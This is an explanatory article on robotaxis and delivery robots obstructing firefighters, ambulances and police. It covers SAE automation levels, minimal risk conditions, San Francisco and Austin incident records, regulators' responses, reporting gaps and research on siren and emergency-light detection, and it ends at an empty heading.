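# Autonomous vehicles and robots obstructing emergency responders

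## What driverless vehicles are supposed to do near an emergency

In 2026 a shooting in Austin, Texas, left three people dead and sent fourteen to hospital. A driverless taxi stopped in the middle of the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene until emergency responders steered the car away. The car had hit nobody. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) use the case in *When Stopping Fails* to show how a stop that avoids a collision can still delay a rescue.

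A driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders (firefighters, paramedics, police officers and dispatchers) when it delays them, takes up their time or enters the emergency scene, which is the area where they are working, whether or not anyone has marked it off. On 8 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about what it called a "clear pattern" of such interference. NHTSA (2026) described vehicles that had driven straight into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

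### How a robotaxi drives itself

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver inside. An automated driving system, made up of the sensors, computers and software on board, drives the car. The company that runs the fleet employs remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. Small delivery robots that carry food along pavements also travel without a driver.

Tandon and colleagues describe the usual design as four stages in sequence. In the perception stage, software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning computes a path that avoids the objects and obeys traffic laws, and control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Some newer designs merge several stages into one trained model, but the sequence is still useful for locating a fault.

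Near an emergency, a mistake in perception can carry through to prediction and planning, because each stage uses the previous one's output. If perception labels a fire engine as an ordinary lorry, prediction will forecast that the vehicle will stop at a red light, and planning will not make the car pull over. The car may drive on smoothly, with both later stages working correctly from the wrong label. Planning can also fail to find a way to the kerb even when perception has identified the fire engine correctly.

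The software also assigns a confidence level to what it detects, forecasts and plans. When confidence falls too low, the vehicle usually slows down, pulls over or stops, and switches on its hazard lights.

### Driving without a human to fall back on

The standard terms for describing this response come from SAE, a society of vehicle engineers. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (level 0) to full (level 5), according to the roles the design gives the human user, the automated system and the rest of the vehicle.

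*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) explains how the J3016 levels divide the work of driving between a person and the automated system. This work, called the dynamic driving task, consists of watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, controlling direction and speed, and using lights to make the vehicle easier to see. From level 3 upwards, the automated driving system does all of this. At level 3, a person must still be ready to take over if something fails. At levels 4 and 5, the system must handle its own failures without relying on a person to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4.

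The operational design domain separates level 4 from level 5. J3016, as ACT Research quotes it, defines this as "the specific conditions under which" a system should function. In practice, a company limits its vehicles to certain streets, speeds and weather. It can also shrink the domain when something goes wrong. After its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, Waymo took them off freeways altogether. No company can deal with emergencies that way, because a fire can break out on any street it serves. NHTSA made a similar point in its July letter, which said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use that term when a system may work as built but still falls short of the task.

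When a level 4 vehicle leaves its operating domain or suffers a failure, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition. Bogdoll and colleagues quote the definition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car parked on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing qualifies. It is much less clear whether the case that matters most to an ambulance driver, a car stopped in a live traffic lane, also qualifies.

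Under J3016, the minimal risk condition varies with the type of failure, the system's domain and the circumstances at the time, which comes close to defining it as whatever the system can manage. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the automated driving system can achieve, given its own limits and those of the vehicle and the road. The *expected* condition is the best stop that the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings would permit, ignoring the system's own limits.

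If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car physically cannot reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane satisfies both definitions. The same is true when a blizzard closes a narrow road to everyone. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, however, the car could still roll to the shoulder, but the automated driving system cannot find the way. Stopping in the lane is then the attainable condition but falls short of the expected one, so the system has failed, even if nobody is to blame for the collision.

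Without a minimum standard of this kind, according to the essay, level 4 loses its meaning. Any system that reliably stops in its lane could qualify as having reached its own minimal risk condition, and level 3 would disappear as a separate category. A drawback of the proposal, acknowledged in the essay, is that engineers would have to draw a line between the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is hard to say which side a brake actuator falls on.

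The Austin robotaxi seems to have failed the stricter test. Responders were able to steer it away, so neither the vehicle's condition nor the road can have prevented it from stopping somewhere better. But even the expected condition only addresses the risk of a crash. A car that pulls onto a shoulder fully meets it but may still be where a fire engine needs to pass. This is Tandon and colleagues' main criticism of the concept, and it is why engineers and cities disagree about stopping as a default.

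A stopped vehicle can request help from a person elsewhere, either a remote assistant or a remote driver. A remote assistant answers the vehicle's queries or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes this as guidance without direct control. A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes the vehicle directly. The vocabulary of BSI (2023), the British standards body, also applies the term to someone who watches the road remotely, ready to intervene at once.

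### The duty to yield

American traffic laws are fairly uniform on what a human driver must do when a siren approaches. Under California's vehicle code, which is typical, every other driver must yield to an approaching emergency vehicle with its siren and red light on, immediately pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay there until it has passed. Drivers who impede responders risk fines and even jail, as NHTSA reminded developers in its letter. People at the scene can also override the ordinary rules. For example, drivers must obey a police officer who waves them through a red light or directs them into the wrong lane.

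These duties assume that the vehicle has a driver. A robotaxi's passenger is not driving, and may be asleep or absent. A remote assistant advises the software but does not drive, so the duties do not fit that person well either. The company is the obvious candidate, but it cannot be jailed, and an officer at the kerb has nobody to ticket. California's equivalent of a traffic ticket is a notice of noncompliance, which goes to the vehicle's manufacturer.

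The rule poses a practical difficulty as well as the legal one, because it is short and leaves a good deal to the driver's judgement. People who hear a siren look for its source, watch what the cars ahead are doing, and work out whether there is room at the kerb or whether it would be better to clear the junction first. Engineers have to write software that makes each of those judgements reliably. The law also tells drivers to move aside before they stop, and a robotaxi that responds to uncertainty by halting in its lane skips the first step.

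Companies accept this aim, at least in writing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, Waymo stated that it had designed its system with features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles". NHTSA wrote more bluntly in its letter that the technology must support responders' efforts and "get out of the way".

### Three kinds of obstruction

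The incidents on record fall into three kinds, which call for different remedies.

A vehicle blocks a route when it stands or moves in the path of responders on their way somewhere else. The Austin robotaxi blocked an ambulance, and in 2025 a food-delivery robot blocked a fire engine. San Francisco's transport agency has also reported driverless cars blocking fire stations. Moving over one lane may be enough to clear the way, if the vehicle does it in time.

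Some driverless vehicles drive into the area where responders are working. Tandon and colleagues cite a 2024 account from California of driverless cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires. To avoid this, a car has to notice the scene early enough to choose another route, since stopping late may only leave it in the middle of the scene.

A vehicle that freezes at a scene stops in or beside the area and does not leave, so someone has to break off other work to deal with it. Responders then need a quick way to move it, and the San Francisco agency has complained that taking over manually requires complicated steps.

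An incident can be of more than one kind. A car that enters a scene may well freeze there, and the Austin robotaxi blocked a route because it had frozen. NHTSA's list also includes failing to recognise lights, flares and cones, but that is better seen as a cause, since it can lead to any of the three kinds of incident.

### The tasks in order

To avoid all this, a driverless vehicle and its company have to manage five things, roughly in this order:

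1. Recognise an emergency vehicle or scene from signs such as sirens, lights, cones, smoke and people in uniform.
2. Choose how to react, whether by pulling over, stopping, turning away or driving on.
3. Get help from a remote human if the software cannot resolve the situation.
4. Obey the responders at the scene, and give them a manual override, which is a way to switch off the automated driving system and move the vehicle themselves.
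5. Clear the road and keep other vehicles away, including when officials send a geofencing directive (an electronic order to take a fleet out of an area and keep it out) or when many vehicles fail at once.

The software handles the first two tasks, often with only seconds to act. People handle the rest, and a failure at any point tends to leave more work for the next person. In Austin, responders ended up behind the steering wheel. Delivery robots have the same tasks, but on pavements, kerbs and crossings instead of in traffic lanes.

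### Who regulates the fleets, and how large they are

Much of the American experience comes from California, where three public bodies share the oversight:

- NHTSA polices safety defects in vehicles nationwide and oversees recalls, which for a robotaxi often amount to a software update.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles on the state's roads, and can restrict them.
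- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers in them and collects data on the rides.

Events in November 2026 illustrated the first two. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the department restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV has no authority outside California, and Waymo itself suspended freeway trips elsewhere.

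Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo then filed with NHTSA. One covers the closed freeway lanes, for which the company was still working on a lasting remedy. The other covers how its cars respond to police and other emergency personnel who direct traffic by hand at intersections. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

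The filings also provide the best count of Waymo's fleet. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be every Waymo robotaxi in the country, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A June recall listed 3,871, but that figure covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system (NHTSA, 2026). The November total also includes the sixth, so the difference is only a rough guide to growth. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis.

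Waymo operated in 15 American cities by mid-November, but its cars are spread very unevenly. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a September breakdown by Bloomberg that lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix, over 300 in Austin and a few dozen in Denver. A fire department in San Francisco therefore encounters them far more often than one in Denver does.

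Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to CPUC data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles its cars drove had no passenger on board, so a responder who walks up to a stopped robotaxi may well find nobody inside to speak to. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If each car kept obstructing responders at the current rate, a fleet of that size would do so more than four times as often.

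## How often it happens and how much harm it does

Nobody knows how often autonomous vehicles and robots currently obstruct emergency responders. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA cited "multiple instances" of interference but gave no number. San Francisco has kept records since 2022, but its transport agency, SFMTA, told the CPUC after a December 2025 power cut that those records "cannot provide a comprehensive view" of how stalled robotaxis had affected emergency response. The evidence consists of a few dozen detailed reports, some partial counts and a lot of press coverage.

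### The main incidents

At 4:06 on the morning of 5 April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a call reached a rubbish truck that had stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have gone round it, but a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, came up the opposite lane and stopped alongside the truck. An officer wrote in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* report that the engine was "dead in the water" until the truck's driver came to help.

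Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, published dozens more reports that firefighters wrote in 2023. The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) describes two clashes that August. Later incidents are less well documented. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, has described the power cut, and two AI incident databases have entries on incidents in Texas: the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (2026) and the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026). Woodard's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (2026) describes a video of the most recent case.

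| Date | Place | Company | What it obstructed | How long | Who moved the vehicle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Apr 2022 | San Francisco, 17th Street | Cruise | Fire engine on a call | No figure | Rubbish-truck driver freed the engine | San Francisco Fire Department |
| 22 Jan 2023 | San Francisco, Hayes Street | Cruise | Crew and hoses at a fire | No figure | Firefighter broke a window to stop it | Mission Local |
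| 24 Jan 2023 | San Francisco, Laguna and Hayes | Cruise | Stood on a hose in use | Several minutes, then several more | Unclear, after an intercom call | Mission Local |
| 21 Mar 2023 | San Francisco, Newhall Street | Waymo | Fire engine on a call | About 1 minute | Unclear | Mission Local |
| 4 May 2023 | San Francisco, Station 36 | Unnamed | Fire engine leaving its station | No figure | Drove off as the engine backed in | Mission Local |
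| 5 Jun 2023 | San Francisco, Powell Street station | Waymo | Fire engine leaving on an urgent call | Over 2 minutes | Unclear; Waymo employee tried to override it | Mission Local |
| 7 Jun 2023 | San Francisco, same station | Waymo | Fire engine in its station | Over 8 minutes | Unclear, after a remote call to Waymo | Mission Local |
| 14 Jul 2023 | San Francisco, Post and Larkin | Cruise | Ladder truck at an apartment fire | At least 30 seconds | No record | Mission Local |
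| 26 Jul 2023 | San Francisco, Balboa Street | Cruise | Stood beside an engine at a fire | About 30 minutes | No record | Mission Local |
| 14 Aug 2023 | San Francisco, Seventh and Harrison | Cruise | Ambulance leaving with a patient (disputed) | Up to about 90 seconds | Cruise, after the ambulance had left | The New York Times |
| 17 Aug 2023 | San Francisco, Tenderloin | Cruise | Collided with a fire engine on a call | No figure | No record | The New York Times |
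| 20 Dec 2025 | San Francisco | Waymo | An ambulance, and crews going to two fires | 40 minutes (ambulance) | No record for these cars | SFCTA |
| 1 Mar 2026 | Austin | Waymo | Ambulance going to a mass shooting | Briefly | Accounts differ | AI Incident Database |
| By June 2026 | Dallas | Waymo | Crews at a fatal gas explosion | Over 3 minutes | No record | OECD |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco | Waymo | Police holding back traffic | No figure | No record | Woodard |

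Where the reports give a duration, the obstruction usually lasted a few minutes, and responders could seldom shorten it by moving the car themselves. On 9 May 2023 a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station. A firefighter pounded on the window until it opened, then leaned in and called the company. An attendant replied that neither of them could move the car. The window closed mid-conversation, and the truck had to drive round the block.

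The gap between August 2023 and December 2025 partly reflects a real decline. The Verge's *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline* (2024) reported that the fire department's figures had fallen, mostly because Cruise had grounded its fleet. The improvement does not seem to have lasted. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (April 2026), fire chief Patrick Rabbitt said that Waymo was "frequently now blocking our fire stations" and mentioned behaviour the department had not seen for a few years.

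### San Francisco against the companies, 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 Cruise and Waymo each asked the California Public Utilities Commission for permission to run paid driverless rides across all of San Francisco, at any hour and with no limit on the number of cars. The city protested. It had received 92 reports of unplanned stops between 29 May and 31 December, according to *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023). It wanted the commission to collect more data and approve growth in steps, with each step depending on performance.

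In its draft decision in May 2023, the commission accepted that interference with emergency scenes was hazardous, but still recommended approval without conditions. The city replied with 18 written reports from firefighters. By 7 August, when the commission held a hearing on the problem, the fire department had 55 reports. Mission Local dated most of them to April or later.

Jeanine Nicholson, then the fire chief, presented the department's case in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023). The city sorted the reports into cars that stopped in the way of a fire engine or a station door, cars that hit or nearly hit people and equipment, and cars that drove into an emergency operation or erratically near one. When a car blocked a station, another crew had to come from further away, and when one blocked a street, the engine had to back out or go round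 the block.

The department worried about injuries as well as delay. If a car runs over an empty hose, its wheels can drag the hose along and sweep firefighters off their feet. A full hose can burst, which cuts off the water. On 12 June a Cruise car drove towards a firefighter who was guiding an engine in reverse. The firefighter had to jump clear, and the unguided engine hit a parked car.

Nicholson also objected to crews having to deal with the vehicles, telling the commission, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles." A driver who blocks an engine will usually respond to a shout or a wave, but a crew dealing with a robotaxi had to telephone the company or talk to its staff through the car window. Deputy Chief Darius Luttropp pointed out that firefighters do not usually carry phones on calls. Nicholson argued that letting the companies expand at their own discretion would further strain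 an already stretched department.

At the hearing, Waymo said it had trained 2,500 responders, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments, though the city complained that the training did not address the current problems. Both companies also disclosed, for the first time, how long they took to retrieve a car after certain unexpected stops. Cruise averaged 14 minutes across 177 retrievals and Waymo averaged 10 minutes across 58, according to *San Francisco’s Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later described the downside as "a 15-minute traffic delay" set against a large public benefit.

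On 10 August the commission approved both requests by three votes to one, California Globe reported. The majority reasoned that the companies had met its existing rules. The city considered those rules the main problem, because they did not require a company to avoid obstructing responders or even to record when it had. Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma called the conclusion that the companies had a good safety record "short-sighted". John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021.

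### The ambulance dispute and the cut to Cruise's fleet

Four days after the vote, paramedics put a tourniquet on the leg of a badly injured pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets and loaded him into an ambulance. They wrote in their report that they could not leave at first because two Cruise cars were not moving, and that the delay, "no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome". The man died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital.

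According to the report, the two cars were stopped in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane one-way street, and the ambulance could not leave until a police vehicle in another lane moved. Cruise denied delaying anyone. In a statement carried by KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*, the company said one car left when the light turned green and the other stopped to yield to the responders directing traffic. It said other vehicles, including a second ambulance, passed the stopped car on its right.

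In footage Cruise showed to The New York Times, one car appeared to leave before the patient was aboard the ambulance, and the other stayed until the ambulance had gone. The ambulance passed the remaining car about 90 seconds after the crew had loaded the patient. Nicholson replied that "seconds matter" and that responders had been unable to get to the patient, a different complaint from the one in the paramedics' report.

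The account of the death changed in September. Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* reported that the pedestrian, a 69-year-old man named Sammy Davis, fell while crossing behind a city bus, which then ran over him. The fire department and the transport agency said in a joint statement that the chief had not attributed the death to Cruise, and called press reports to the contrary "inaccurate" (SFist, 2023).

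The statement settled less than some later summaries suggest. The AI Incident Database's *Cruise Robotaxi Initially Blamed for Ambulance Delay* gives the city's position as that the delay did not contribute to the death. But the officials quoted addressed only what the chief had or had not attributed to Cruise, not whether the ambulance lost time. The footage supports Cruise on one important point, that there was room to pass on the right. But Cruise chose what to show, and a few weeks later California's DMV took away its permit amid claims that it had paused a video of another crash before the worst part. The ambulance was most likely delayed by well under 90 seconds, too short a time for anyone to say that the delay changed the outcome for a man with severe head injuries.

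On 17 August a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine answering a call with its lights and siren on. The car's passenger went to hospital with what the company believed were "non-severe injuries" (Fortune, 2023). The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed to a limit of 50 cars by day and 150 at night (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis*). Cruise had put its driverless fleet at 390 cars in July and had talked of multiplying it within six months.

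*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the fire department's eventual total as 74 reports. Cruise's service continued despite those reports and the city's appeal. In October, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim about 20 feet. Cruise then lost its permit to run without a driver and never regained it.

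### Who counts, and what they miss

A fire department has a report of an incident only if an officer finds time to write one after the call. In San Francisco, the reports go to a deputy chief, who raises them with the company operating the vehicle. Cities also log complaints from residents and their own staff, and Austin publishes its log as an online dashboard. San Francisco had logged almost 600 incidents by June 2023, most of which had nothing to do with an emergency. The city thought this was probably a fraction of the total, partly because many stops happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

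The companies hold much better data, since every car records its own journey. But they used their own definition of a retrieval in the figures they disclosed in 2023, and the city could not tell when they had started timing each one. They also left out every case in which staff got the car moving again remotely, which is how a company would hope to resolve an obstruction.

Incident databases mostly measure press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Austin shooting is based on four news items and was created more than three months after the event. The database groups similar events under one entry, so counting entries would not show how often they happen. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, and its description of the Dallas case is AI-generated.

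Federal reporting covers crashes, so it omits incidents in which a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance without hitting anything. Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Of the incidents in the table, only the collision of 17 August 2023 was clearly a crash.

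California's new rules will provide some of the missing data. Companies must now report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it, and must say whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They would still not have to report a car that blocks a fire engine for two minutes and then drives away by itself.

These counts do not measure well the time responders lose to less dramatic calls. In San Francisco, officers often go out to stalled robotaxis, and Waymo's staff have asked for checks on passengers who did not get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep. Austin's city council heard in April 2026 that such calls are "very resource-heavy", according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026). Waymo says it has since cut the calls it makes about passengers by more than half.

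All the totals rise with the size of the fleet, because more cars meet more fire engines. They also rise when people report incidents more diligently. In June 2023 San Francisco's firefighters replaced their general form with one headed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", which makes reports more likely. The city was also gathering evidence for its case against expansion. KALW (2023) reported Nicholson's statement that five of the 55 incidents came in the week before the hearing. More cars, worse driving and more diligent reporting could each explain that, and the totals alone are not enough to separate their effects.

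### A rough rate

An approximate rate can be calculated for the summer of 2023. Cruise said that its cars had driven more than 3 million miles without a driver, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*. Dividing the fire department's 55 reports by that mileage gives about 18 reports per million miles, or one for every 55,000 miles.

The rate is a rough estimate. The reports include Waymo's cars but the mileage does not, which makes the rate too high. Some of Cruise's miles may have been driven in other cities, which would make it too low. Under-reporting could matter more than either. The true rate was about 37 cases per million miles if firefighters reported half of them, and about 180, or one every 5,500 miles, if they reported one in ten.

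The 2023 rate gives implausibly high figures for 2026. By early that year Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, which at that rate would mean more than 70 reports a week nationally. Close to 20 of those would come from San Francisco, which has roughly a quarter of the fleet. Yet in July 2026 a fire department spokesman counted 31 internal reports altogether, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). He did not say what period they covered, but even if all 31 dated from the previous three months, they would average between two and three a week.

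The recorded rate has probably fallen substantially. This must be partly because Cruise, which accounted for many of the worst cases in 2023, is gone. Waymo's software may also have improved, and officers may have stopped writing up incidents that no longer surprise them. Chief Rabbitt's remarks in April are a reason not to attribute the whole fall to better driving.

The San Francisco reports cover only driverless cars. Without knowing how often human drivers obstruct emergency responders, we cannot tell whether a robotaxi is worse than the average driver. People do block fire engines, and in April 2022 a human driver's rubbish truck blocked half the street. California fines drivers $490 for failing to yield, but counting fines would miss every driver whom no officer stopped. Firefighters say the difference is that they can usually wave a person out of the way within seconds.

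### What a lost minute costs

The effect of delay is best known for cardiac arrest. Survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for every minute before a defibrillator shock if nobody gives CPR, and by 3 to 4 per cent if a bystander does, according to the American Heart Association's guidelines. At those rates, a two-minute delay like the one at the Powell Street station in June 2023 would cut a patient's chances of survival by between 6 and 20 per cent, assuming the blocked crew would have been the first to arrive with a defibrillator.

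No simple figure captures the harm from delays in treating severe bleeding, because so much depends on whether someone has already slowed the blood loss. Nicholson told the commission that a fire can double in size in a minute.

No death has been firmly traced to an obstruction. Koopman and Widen found that none of the incidents of interference in San Francisco's reports had been definitively shown to have harmed anyone. They list the crash with the fire engine separately. It injured a passenger and is the clearest case of physical harm from a robotaxi's failure to yield. In Austin, the ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patients. A 40-minute ambulance delay during the power cut is more worrying, but SFCTA does not say in its account what happened to the patient.

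The absence of any death traced to an obstruction is weak evidence that obstructions are harmless. Suppose that one blocked call in a hundred is a cardiac arrest, and that the delay lowers the patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points. Fifty-five obstructions would then cause about 0.06 deaths on average, so the most likely number of deaths is zero. If a delay did cause a death, nobody could prove it, because most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even when help comes promptly. Detecting the danger would require data on thousands of cases, which nobody has collected.

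### Why a good crash record does not settle it

The companies' main reply is that their cars crash less than people do. Waymo's comparison with human drivers over 170 million miles shows 92 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or worse, 83 per cent fewer that set off an airbag and 82 per cent fewer that cause any injury, according to The Verge. Waymo estimates that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. When CNN reviewed hundreds of incidents of all kinds in 2026, Waymo said they were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026).

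These are large benefits, and nothing in the record of obstructions suggests harm on a similar scale. But crash statistics count only the people a vehicle hits or carries, so the comparison omits any harm to patients whose ambulances are delayed. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance adds nothing to the crash figures, and may even improve them if it stopped to avoid a collision.

Koopman and Widen trace this blind spot to the engineering standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines harm as injury to people and a hazard as something caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A car that stops because it was designed to stop when uncertain is not malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies like those NHTSA complained of in its letter, but Koopman and Widen argue that its working assumption is still that losses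 mostly come from crashes.

Autonomous vehicles may also benefit some people while delaying emergency help for others. Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports came from in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency crews in the country. A lower citywide crash rate does not show that people there are better off.

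## Recognising an emergency vehicle or scene

A driverless vehicle has to notice an approaching fire engine and recognise when the street ahead has become an emergency scene. Sirens and flashing lights are meant to make a moving emergency vehicle obvious, but there is no such standard signal for a scene. Responders mark the scene with whatever they have to hand, and it changes as they work.

### Hearing a siren

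A siren often gives the earliest warning of an emergency vehicle, because sound travels round corners and past lorries that block a camera's view. *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a siren detector for Apollo, the driverless system of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

One siren detector uses two cheap microphone devices mounted at the back of a car's roof, each with channels facing front, back, left and right. A filter removes sound outside 500 to 1,800 hertz, the range most likely to contain a siren. A neural network then takes half a second of sound from all eight channels and estimates whether there is a siren, which direction it is coming from and how far away it is. It estimates direction mainly from timing, since a sound from the left reaches the left-hand microphones slightly before the right-hand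 ones. The calculation takes about 50 milliseconds.

To train the network, the team put a siren on a second car and tracked both cars to within a few centimetres. This gave them 20 hours of sirens at known distances in city driving. Between 10 and 50 metres, the detector found 99.16 per cent of the sirens. Its median error was about 10 degrees in direction and 9 metres in distance.

That is accurate enough for a car to detect that a siren is near, but often too rough for it to decide where to go. At 50 metres, an error of 10 degrees shifts the fire engine's apparent position sideways by almost 9 metres, or more than two lanes. The mean direction error was twice the median, so a minority of estimates must have been badly wrong. Echoes are one plausible cause, because in a street lined with tall buildings the strongest sound may come off a wall, and the estimate will then point there instead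 of at the siren.

The car also has little time to react. The team discarded recordings made more than 100 metres away because the siren was barely audible, and a fire engine travelling at 40 miles per hour covers that distance in under six seconds. Wind and traffic noise can shorten the range further. If the software checks six overlapping half-second clips every second, an error in one clip in a hundred would cause more than three false alarms a minute. Engineers can prevent most of these by making the software wait until it detects a siren in several clips, but the car then reacts later.

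### Seeing the lights

Cameras can locate an emergency vehicle much more precisely once it is in view. They are also essential when a crew drives with its lights on and its siren off, as some do at night. *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to find the lights and ignore the rest of the vehicle, because ambulances and fire engines can look different even in neighbouring towns. No suitable collection of images existed, so the researchers took about 3,000 from YouTube videos. Their system uses four wide-angle cameras to cover every direction. It reached 94.7 per cent accuracy and found 94.1 per cent of its targets on test images, and it detected lights up to 70 metres away in road tests. The system detects the blue lights common in Europe, so an American version would also need training on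 red ones.

Engineers set the confidence threshold above which the software counts a light. When Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues raised this threshold from 0.50 to 0.75, false detections fell from about 5 per cent of all detections to almost none, but the system found only 61 per cent of real light clusters, down from 88 per cent. If a company raises the threshold to stop its cars braking for shop signs, the cars will therefore miss more ambulances unless it also improves the detector.

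Flashing lights can also make the vehicle carrying them harder to detect, especially in the dark. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested popular open-source detectors on video of a parked car, filmed through a Tesla's front camera with the parked car's emergency lights off and then on. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but rose and fell with the flashes when the lights were on, sometimes dropping below 0.4. In one pair of images, it fell from 0.98 to 0.03.

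Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detectors, so their result shows a possible weakness but does not explain any particular crash. Lidar and radar are not affected by camera glare, so the problem is less serious for robotaxis that have them. Still, NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency flashing lights.

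Combining sound and video should help, since microphones are less reliable in noisy streets and cameras are less reliable at night or when obstacles block the view. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (John and Dabaja, 2026) tested this on 281 short clips of ambulances, fire engines, police cars and ordinary traffic. The model was 66.6 per cent accurate with both sound and video, about 56 per cent with sound alone and about 52 per cent with video alone. The improvement is more informative than the low overall accuracy, because a robotaxi has to yield to all three kinds of emergency vehicle and need not tell them apart, and because the model was small and used frames of only 64 by 64 pixels.

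### The fire engine at Turk and Polk

The Cruise car that collided with a San Francisco fire engine on 17 August 2023 seems to have detected the engine but then made errors in tracking it and predicting its path.

The collision happened at Turk and Polk streets shortly after 10 p.m., according to Fortune. Cruise said in its *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), published the next day, that the car had identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise. Buildings hid the fire engine until it was very close to the junction. The car recognised the engine almost as soon as it came into view, but had trouble working out its path because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get round the red light. The car braked too late to avoid the collision.

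This preliminary account came from a company with an interest in the outcome. If it is right, the software detected the siren and the vehicle but predicted the vehicle's movements poorly. Most vehicles stay in their lanes and stop at red lights, so a system trained on ordinary traffic will tend to predict that a fire engine will do the same. Crews on an urgent call leave their lanes and drive through red lights when the road is blocked. Blind corners, which are also common in a dense city, can hide an approaching vehicle. A driver who hears a siren but cannot see where it is coming from can deal with both problems by slowing down before the junction.

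According to Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023), the company changed its cars to slow to 70 per cent of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren, even with no emergency vehicle in view. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car that had been driving at the limit would need about half as much road to brake. Cruise also gave its cars extra places to stop before a junction, and improved their predictions of whether a fire engine would drive through a red light and how fast.

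### Why scenes are harder to read

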